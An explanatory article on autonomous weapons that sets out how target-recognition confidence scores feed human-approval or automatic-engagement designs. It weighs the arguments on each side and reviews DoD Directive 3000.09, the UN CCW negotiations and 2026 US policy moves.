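# Human approval or automatic engagement: how autonomous weapons should use uncertainty about their targets

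## How a target estimate becomes a decision to fire

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses roughly this definition, and according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, so do the International Committee of the Red Cross and many of the weapons' critics. The definition also covers the guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

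Many newer weapons, and the computer programs that help staff officers choose targets, rely on automated target recognition, which is software that detects objects in images or other sensor data and labels them as possible targets. The software can be wrong, so it usually gives each label a confidence score, a number (or sometimes just "high" or "low") for how likely the identification is to be right. An armed force can show this score to a person who decides whether to attack, or it can let the weapon attack by itself whenever the score passes a limit that people set in advance. Soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners disagree about which is better, and under what conditions.

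### From sensor reading to score

In a hypothetical case, a small drone flies over farmland with a camera pointed at the ground, and a truck-sized vehicle stands beside a barn. The camera records a grid of brightness values, which doesn't yet distinguish the vehicle from the barn. A detection program scans the grid for patches that resemble the objects in its training images and draws a box around one of them. A classifier then scores the contents of the box against a fixed list of categories, and the scores typically add up to 100%. In this case, it gives 87% to "vehicle, hostile", 9% to "vehicle, civilian" and 4% to everything else. The system keeps the top label and its score, and a tracking program follows the box from one frame to the next. The engagement, meaning the decision to use a weapon against this target and the attack that follows, comes only after these steps.

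The classifier has to infer hostility from visible features such as shape, paint scheme or a gun mount, because a camera cannot detect allegiance. It has learned which features went with the label "hostile" in its training data, and a farmer's truck may share several of them.

Older air-defence weapons go through the same sequence with much simpler tests. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the steps for the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships at close range. The gun checks whether an object is getting nearer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects that are heading for the ship within a set band of speeds, which the crew can adjust. None of these tests uses a percentage. They also measure how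 an object moves, not what it is, so crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into air-defence systems to work out where it is safe to fire. Missile-defence systems often add a radio query, "identification friend or foe", but in practice a reply can only confirm a friend, and the lack of a reply doesn't establish what the object is.

### One classifier, two designs

Now give the drone's output, "vehicle, hostile, 87%", to two different designs.

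Under human approval, the operator's screen shows the target's label and the drone's confidence in it, say 87%, next to the video. The drone attacks only if the operator approves the target. Under automatic engagement, the drone compares the 87% with a threshold that someone stored before take-off. If the threshold is 85%, the drone attacks. If it is 90%, the drone flies on or makes a referral, which means it declines to decide and either passes the case to a person or waits for a better look.

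People make decisions in both designs, but at different times and with different knowledge. Whoever stored the 85% decided how the weapon would treat a whole class of objects, perhaps hours earlier and without having seen the vehicle beside the barn. A later SIPRI study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, draws a similar contrast between an autonomous weapon, which carries out a general decision that people made in advance, and advisory software, whose user makes the particular decision. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, accordingly does not count the human-approval design as an autonomous weapon, even though the software that finds the target may be identical.

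The first design normally has a threshold as well. The software needs some score below which it proposes nothing, because otherwise it would fill the operator's screen with harmless objects such as tractors. The engagement threshold is therefore the lowest confidence at which a system proposes an attack or carries one out. The operator never sees objects that score below it, and so cannot correct the software when it misses a real target.

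Suppose the truck does belong to a farmer. In the second design, the false identification leads straight to an attack unless something interrupts it. In the first, it causes harm only if the operator acts on it. SIPRI therefore calls the risk direct in the second design and indirect in the first. How much protection the operator's review gives depends largely on what other information the operator has. A second camera angle, a report from nearby troops or a map of local farms can reveal errors that the classifier could not catch. An operator who has only the same grainy picture can add little beyond better visual judgment, and may end up relying on the classifier's estimate.

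### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers have long described such arrangements by a person's place in "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase at least as far back as a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The three-way version now in general use appears in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons:

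- **Human in the loop:** the weapon attacks only after a person approves that target or group of targets.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once activated, the weapon selects and attacks with no person approving or able to intervene.

"Group of targets" needs a limit, or the first category would swallow the others. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), draws it at a particular formation of tanks, as opposed to a particular model of tank. An operator who approves "that column on the road" is in the loop. One who approves "any tank of this type in the valley" is not. (American official usage also differs from the campaigners': as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out, the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with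 a human on the loop as well as those with nobody there.)

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the military to stop using the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", because which one applies depends on what one counts as the loop. The article gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including switching the cruise control on and off, but is on the loop, watching, if it covers only the control of speed and distance. The same problem arises with weapons. Some would say that a commander who orders a launch is in the loop, whereas Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, says that a person who gives only the initial order is out of it.

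Much of the ambiguity in these terms goes away if "the loop" always means the decision whether to attack a particular target. Some remains because the categories describe a weapon in its current mode, and the same hardware can move between them. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself.

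A weapon can also change category when nobody intends it to. Suppose jamming cuts the radio link to the drone over the farm. If its software strictly requires an approval, the drone can no longer attack, and it circles, flies home or crashes. If the drone attacks by default and the operator holds only a stop button, the button no longer works and the human is out of the loop, unless the programmers made the drone hold fire when the link drops. If the software instead falls back on its own stored threshold when the link drops, the human goes directly from in the loop to out of it. Users can also choose to do without the link from the start. PAX's *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* cites a UN report that the Kargu, a small explosive drone which a soldier normally controls remotely, had flown in Libya programmed to attack without that contact.

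Too little time can have much the same effect as jamming. The Rapier, a British air-defence missile, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching, according to SIPRI's 2017 survey. A supervisor with a stop button has to notice, understand and react within that time. For this reason, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

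### Where existing systems fall

Air-defence systems are the most widespread weapons with automatic modes; SIPRI found that at least 89 countries have them. Close-in guns such as the Phalanx are a last line of defence, and SIPRI assumes that they normally run with a human on the loop. Crews of longer-range systems such as Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome choose the mode according to the threat and how near it is. Crews of ships with the American Aegis combat system reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Surroundings also matter. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, rates the risk of collateral damage as relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself. The land version of the Phalanx can engage only incoming projectiles, whereas the naval version can also fire on fast attack boats. SIPRI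 attributes this difference mainly to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land.

Loitering munitions circle over an area, look for a target and dive into it. They could fall anywhere on the scale from human approval to automatic engagement. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) found that many reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike, partly because of the many civilians and civilian objects on the ground. Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* explains that a munition is not autonomous under the American definition if it only waits for a good moment to hit a target a person has already chosen.

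Terminal guidance is easy to confuse with target selection. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile chooses a tank and fires, and the missile's infrared seeker steers it the rest of the way. Some drones work similarly. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and software tracks it for the last stretch of flight, even if the radio link fails. A person has chosen the target, so a human is in the loop, provided the software does not switch to a different vehicle on the way. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, narrow target recognition was routine in Ukraine by 2026. Most drones still depended on a continuous radio link, and a typical strike by one small piloted drone took three to six people. CSIS judged that Russia's V2U drone had come closest to doing the entire job alone.

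Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for people but do not fire. They can help draw up the target list days before a mission, track a person or vehicle during it and assess the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon works only during the mission. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that US forces had used AI in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the 2026 operations against Iran. That averages one target about every three minutes, which gives some idea of how quickly people have to review such advice. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a single target, since many teams may have worked in parallel. CSIS would count the software itself as an autonomous weapon once it can select targets and direct weapons against them without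 an operator.

### Four things that can happen to advice

When a person decides whether the score leads to an attack, the system's output is advice. The advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it, which makes four possible outcomes. Researchers count these outcomes in experiments on operators. Suppose the drone's operator reviews 100 vehicles, all labeled "hostile, 87%", and the score is calibrated, meaning that 87 of them really are hostile. The split between following and rejecting is invented for illustration.

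| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (87 vehicles)** | 80 attacks on hostile vehicles | 7 hostile vehicles get away |
| **Advice is wrong (13 vehicles)** | 9 attacks on the wrong vehicle | 4 mistakes caught |

A weapon with its threshold at 85% would attack all 100 vehicles and be wrong 13 times. The operator makes only 9 wrong attacks, but also lets 7 hostile vehicles go. The weapon therefore makes more correct decisions, 87 to the operator's 84, but also four more wrong attacks. Which one performs better depends on how much worse it is to attack a farmer than to let a soldier go, which accuracy figures don't measure. An operator who approved everything would make the same 100 attacks as the automatic weapon, but more slowly.

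Automation bias means following a system's advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Puscas describes similar failings, over-trust and under-trust in the technology. SIPRI warns that automation bias can turn a person into a passive approver. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

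The table alone does not show whether automation bias or distrust of machines explains the operators' decisions. Some of the 9 wrong attacks may have been unavoidable because nothing on the screen or in the operator's other information pointed to a mistake. Those would be errors, but not automation bias. An operator may also let a hostile vehicle go because a school stands next to it, not because they distrust the machine. A good experiment has to control what evidence its participants can see.

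### The two positions

Some argue that a person must judge each attack before it happens, considering the particular target. The best-known advocate of this position is Human Rights Watch, whose *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input.

The other view is that people can exercise their judgement beforehand, by limiting what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and at what confidence, and then let it act on its own estimate. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the American policy, stresses in his War on the Rocks essay *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this policy does not require a human in the loop. He also argues that jamming in Ukraine has shown why armies need AI-enabled weapons.

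The two sides part on five questions:

1. What does a confidence score mean, and does it still hold in the conditions of a real battle?
2. How certain must an attacker be before attacking?
3. Do operators make good use of the estimates that a system shows them?
4. Does approving an attack amount to controlling it?
5. Who answers for an attack on the wrong target?

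## The case for a person judging each attack

People who defend human judgement over attacks disagree about which attacks should require it. Some would forbid autonomous attacks only when the target is a person. Others would require a person's approval before every attack, even one on an unstaffed radar in a desert. A state could adopt the narrower rule and still let its weapons destroy tanks automatically.

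The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, is close to the narrower rule. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that autonomous weapons should attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

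Under those rules, the drone from the farmland case could attack a tank on its own estimate, within a set area and period, without anyone approving that particular target. It could not attack a soldier on foot, and it could not attack a pickup truck that fighters had borrowed, because such a truck is a military objective only because of how it is used.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on weapons that target people. One of its reasons is that developers can reduce but not eliminate bias in recognition software, and that this bias would do the most harm to groups that already suffer discrimination. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, would instead limit autonomous weapons according to their surroundings. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace,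 where little can confuse a sensor. He wants people to keep making the decision to kill in close combat on the ground.

### Context that a score leaves out

The drone's 87% is based on what the vehicle looks like, but whether anyone may lawfully attack it depends on more than its appearance. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, but it is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, may still match a classifier's profile of a soldier, although the law forbids attacking him. An attacker also has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which an identification score doesn't measure.

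Ramos makes the same argument from the perspective of soldiers on the ground. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers try to tell which from behaviour and social cues as well as shape.

If this is right, the score is one of several pieces of evidence the operator weighs. The operator needs to know whether it measures confidence that the object is a truck or that the truck is hostile, how old the image is, and what other sources report. An operator who sees only "87%" beside an approve button may take it to mean an 87% chance that the attack is lawful.

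### Doubting, waiting and looking again

Defenders of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. Petrov correctly believed that the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that he is presumably the sort of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop.

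A person can have good reason to doubt even an accurate score if they have evidence the drone lacked. Suppose the drone's 87% is calibrated, so the odds that the vehicle is hostile are 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. A patrol then radios the operator that a farmer has parked his truck by the barn. Suppose also that such a report is ten times as likely if the vehicle is civilian as if it is hostile, and that the patrol has not relied on the drone's video. The report lowers the odds to about 0.67 to 1, or a 40% chance that the vehicle is hostile.

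On this view, doubt is a reason to hold fire, and the law of war has a specific rule for cases of doubt. The display should therefore make doubt easy to see and act on. It could show the 9% for "vehicle, civilian" alongside the most likely label, and let the operator request a second pass with the camera. The operator also needs enough time to use these features.

The argument is weaker than the Petrov story makes it seem. A drone can make referrals too, and engineers can feed the patrol's report into its software. The person's remaining advantage is the ability to notice something relevant that nobody planned for. Keating also warns that having a human in the loop does not remove the pitfalls of AI-enabled weapons. Petrov's case cannot show how often operators doubt a machine, which experiments would have to measure.

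### Killing people by classification

The dignity argument is about how a person dies, whether or not the machine has made a mistake. In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). An ICRC expert said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office told reporters that the decision to take a life must "forever remain with the human being" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

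These statements rest on the idea that a person who decides to kill can recognise the target as another human being and hold back for that reason, while a classifier can only match a body to a profile. On this argument, killing by machine wrongs the victim even if he is an enemy soldier and the classifier labelled him correctly.

Critics can point out that an artillery crew firing over a hill doesn't recognise its victims either. The ICRC's own proposal also raises a difficulty for the argument, because it would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside. The crew would die because of a machine's classification, though a defender could answer that the weapon classified only the tank. The argument also requires the operator to do more than click, because someone who approves a label within seconds, without looking at the person on the screen, has hardly recognised anyone.

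Better uncertainty information does not answer this objection. If it is wrong to kill someone because a machine has classified him as a soldier, it is equally wrong whether the classification is 87% or 99.9% likely to be correct.

### Someone to answer for the attack

Campaigners also want a person to approve attacks so that someone can be held responsible for them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, which depends partly on users understanding how their systems function. Armed forces therefore have a reason to store the score, the threshold and whatever else the operator could see. Without such a record, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never received one.

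### If the score were perfectly calibrated

The argument that a person should judge each attack because the target is uncertain would be weakest if the drone's confidence score were perfectly calibrated and reflected everything the operator knows. The drone could then wait or hold fire on the same grounds as a careful person. The argument holds only where people have evidence that the software lacks.

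Part of the argument from context still holds. Developers could try to train a system to estimate whether something is a lawful target at that moment, and calibrated estimates would cover the bus and the surrendering soldier. It is harder to calibrate a system's judgment of whether an attack's military advantage justifies the civilian deaths. Checking calibration requires counting how often the system was right, but people disagree about how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify, and no later observation can settle that disagreement.

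The demand that someone answer for the attack also still applies, because a calibrated confidence of 87% means that about 13 in every 100 attacks will be wrong. The dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so better software gives people who object on those grounds no reason to accept more autonomous weapons. People who object because of doubt and missing context should accept more of them as the software improves.

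### Soldiers also err

Soldiers misidentify targets too, and Ramos's essay describes a time he did. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

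Taken alone, the episode counts against human approval. An experienced leader gave his approval based on several sources, and this did not prevent the outcome. He had no obvious reason for doubt, because the sources all agreed. Ramos himself thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He says that "AI computes; it does not judge," and concludes that a machine should inform such decisions but not make them.

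Ramos goes further and argues that software cannot replace human judgement in close combat, however much data and computing power it has. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others treat the gap between software and human judgement as temporary. Ramos's claim is a forecast about a technology that has been improving quickly, and a soldier can misjudge the crouching child just as a classifier can.

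A better reply to the objection is that human approval and machine identification can work together. If the armed force keeps the software's threshold for proposing an attack unchanged, an operator who can only accept or reject its proposals prevents some wrong attacks, as in the earlier count of 100 vehicles, and adds none. But if commanders lower the threshold because a person will check each proposal, the operator may approve more wrong attacks than an automatic weapon with a stricter threshold would have made.

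The ICRC disputes the claim that new weapons will be more precise. It says that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason not to accept the claim without evidence. But devastation can also result from what commanders choose to bomb, so it doesn't show whether soldiers or software misidentify more targets.

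### The negotiations at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling its legal form. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate based on the group's draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70.

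The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states would have a human assess the legal obligations, would limit the targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and would make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. A separate clause calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft does not require a person to approve each target, and it sets no minimum confidence for an attack.

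Delegates rewrote the text repeatedly in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a June version and two draft reports before the final one. The July draft no longer included the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to keep the references to bias and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), found that wording on human control and protection had dropped out. The December clause on automation bias is therefore evidence that delegates had provisionally accepted it in 2025, but it doesn't prove that they adopted it.

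Some language on human judgement remained, but its meaning is in dispute. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Türkiye understood references to control and human judgement as not requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, it is enough for a person to authorise the mission's limits beforehand. The chair also distinguished a particular formation from a category of targets, much as the Pentagon's directive does. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but gave states enough to begin negotiating.

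The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was to decide whether states would negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one. Stop Killer Robots, cited by JURIST, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already governs the weapons.

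Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of drafting from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

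The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new wording goes further than the 2023 wording by referring to an instrument rather than elements of one, but the instrument's content and legal force remain open. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, and a single state can still block the result.

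## The case for weapons that act on their own estimate within set limits

Supporters of automatic engagement also want people to judge attacks, but they think a commander can do this before launch by setting the drone's limits. On this view, the drone then carries out the commander's decision, much as an artillery shell does, except that it can also abort the strike.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, make the legal case in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argue that no weapon is free of human decisions, because someone has to program it and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly says that the duties to spare civilians and to avoid excessive harm to them bind people, not weapons. So the commander of the drone over the farmland, not the drone itself, has to be satisfied before take-off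 that attacks within the chosen limits will be lawful.

### The score as a gate

Suppose the commander allows attacks on armoured vehicles in a strip of fields four kilometres long, between 5.00 and 5.40 in the morning, with an engagement threshold of 95%. When the camera picks out a vehicle, the drone checks the time and the vehicle's position, type and score, and attacks only if all four fall within the limits. The vehicle beside the barn scored 87%, so the drone leaves it alone. It also leaves alone a tank that scores 99% but stands a kilometre outside the strip, because the score can only narrow what the commander has allowed.

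How much this protects civilians depends on what the drone replaces. Artillery firing at the same fields would hit whatever stood there, so a weapon that holds fire below 95% confidence may well be an improvement. It compares less well with a piloted drone whose operator has heard from a patrol that a farmer parked his truck by the barn.

### Speed and broken links

The argument from speed is strongest in missile defence. Suppose a missile flies at 700 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 20 kilometres away. The crew has less than 29 seconds to stop it. If ten such missiles arrive together and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception, approving all ten takes 50 seconds, so some missiles would hit the ship before the operator could approve shooting them down.

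This argument is hard to apply to a truck parked beside a barn, which will probably still be there in a minute. Even in air defence, the need for speed doesn't excuse wrong identifications like those that led Patriot batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Jamming is a separate reason to let drones choose their own targets, and it applies to slow targets too. An operator can't approve an attack if the drone's video never arrives. Terminal guidance solves part of the problem, but it doesn't help if the jamming starts ten kilometres short of the target. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, but the cable limits their range. The case for letting a drone choose its own target is therefore strongest for mobile targets far behind the front, when a commander knows roughly what is there but not exactly where it is.

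### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger, and it doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure with what may be a rifle has a strong reason to shoot first, whereas a robot can wait until someone shoots at it. Arkin also cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

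Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that sits between the program that picks an action and the weapon. It blocks a shot unless the robot's orders call for the shot and no rule forbids it. If a target's identity is uncertain, the robot can move closer or view it from another side, at a risk that few commanders would ask a soldier to take.

An army that loses a drone instead of a patrol loses money rather than lives, so it can set a stricter score threshold for the drone to fire than a frightened soldier would apply. But armies might instead use the extra safety to take on more missions.

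The survey is good evidence that soldiers behave badly under stress, but it doesn't show that a robot can tell a fighter from a civilian. Arkin's design assumes that sensors will be able to do this and to estimate the uncertainty of their results. If they can't, the governor applies sound rules to a wrong description of the scene. Arkin knows that the technology isn't ready, and has supported a moratorium on deployment until such systems can meet the standard.

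Consistency, which supporters often count as an advantage, also has a drawback. The same software gives the same answer in the twentieth hour of a battle as in the first, unlike the exhausted platoon in Ramos's story. But a thousand drones running that software will also make the same mistakes, while soldiers' mistakes vary more. If one model of farm truck scores 96% as an armoured vehicle, every drone with a threshold of 95% will attack every such truck it meets until somebody notices the error.

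Taking soldiers out of the vehicle also does not guarantee that they are safer. Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how it would stop autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. He also raised the concern that an enemy could trick hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that an ally might then withdraw American access to its bases or airspace.

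### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy formalises the idea of judgement before launch in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) described its core as unchanged.

The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous, and so is a drone that waits for an operator's approval. The same drone becomes an autonomous weapon if its software can use a stored threshold in place of that approval when the link to the operator drops.

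Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government said the phrase refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The appropriate level may differ between a ship's gun and a drone over a village.

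That flexibility is sensible because a single rule would suit one of those weapons badly, but it also makes the requirement hard to fail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

The directive is more concrete about limits. It requires the Department of Defense to confirm through testing that a weapon completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone whose communications are jammed can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. This is the same gate as in the farmland example, but the directive doesn't set a minimum confidence or a maximum error rate for it.

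### Testing and review

The testing rules are meant to prevent unintended engagements. In its 2012 report on the directive, the Federation of American Scientists said the causes the Pentagon had in mind included human error, coding errors, loss of communications and enemy hacking. Testers must therefore try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and test it again after software changes.

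Machine-learning models are difficult to retest. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that a target-recognition model benefits from retraining on fresh data from the front, but that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even a small change to the data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside the companies that build the models, so that review happens during development instead of at the end. That might save time, but someone would still have to test the version that is deployed.

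An autonomous weapon must also pass a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. This is separate from the legal review, which the Pentagon has carried out for new weapons since 1974 and which asks whether a weapon could be used lawfully at all. Four groups of weapons can skip the senior review, though not the legal review or the testing:

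- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that an uncrewed one does not select new targets after losing contact with its operator
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means such as jamming against objects

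The Phalanx falls in the second group when it defends a crewed ship. A loitering munition that hunts for tanks on its own falls in none of the groups.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

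"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz told reporters in 2023, as quoted by Breaking Defense. The directive also doesn't cover early scientific and technological work. Its rules are public, but outsiders can't find out whether a weapon has ever failed them, so it is hard to know how strict the reviewers are. When asked, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)).

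### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text seems to have been published by early December, and Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still treated the existing senior review as current. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to American policy.

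The order requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. The first requirement could lead to a shorter review and the second to a stricter one.

People outside the Pentagon disagree about what the update should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to keep the existing definitions but update them. CSIS wants regulators to adopt its broader definition, which includes targeting software.

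Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been preparing to buy and use many more such machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out plans for a new command for uncrewed systems, with initial operations by October 2027. If the plan succeeds, the reviewers will have much more work.

### Congress and the Kelly amendment

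The department can rewrite a directive because it is the department's own policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the main rules into law through its draft of the annual defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits the measure to Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the wording came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts came from one that Kelly had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

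The committee's text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It would also require that an operator be able to supervise and stop the weapon, that a fail-safe allow manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Nobody could use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

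O'Shaughnessy and Oyer overstate the amendment's effect when they write that it would block the removal of people from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and a commander who sets the limits before launch could claim to bear ultimate responsibility. The requirements for supervision and a means of stopping the weapon would be more restrictive. Taken literally, they would be hard to reconcile with a drone built to keep hunting after jamming has cut its link, and that ability is one of the main reasons for wanting such a drone.

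The House committee's version was less detailed, but it told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, the Arms Control Association reports. It would also have extended the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

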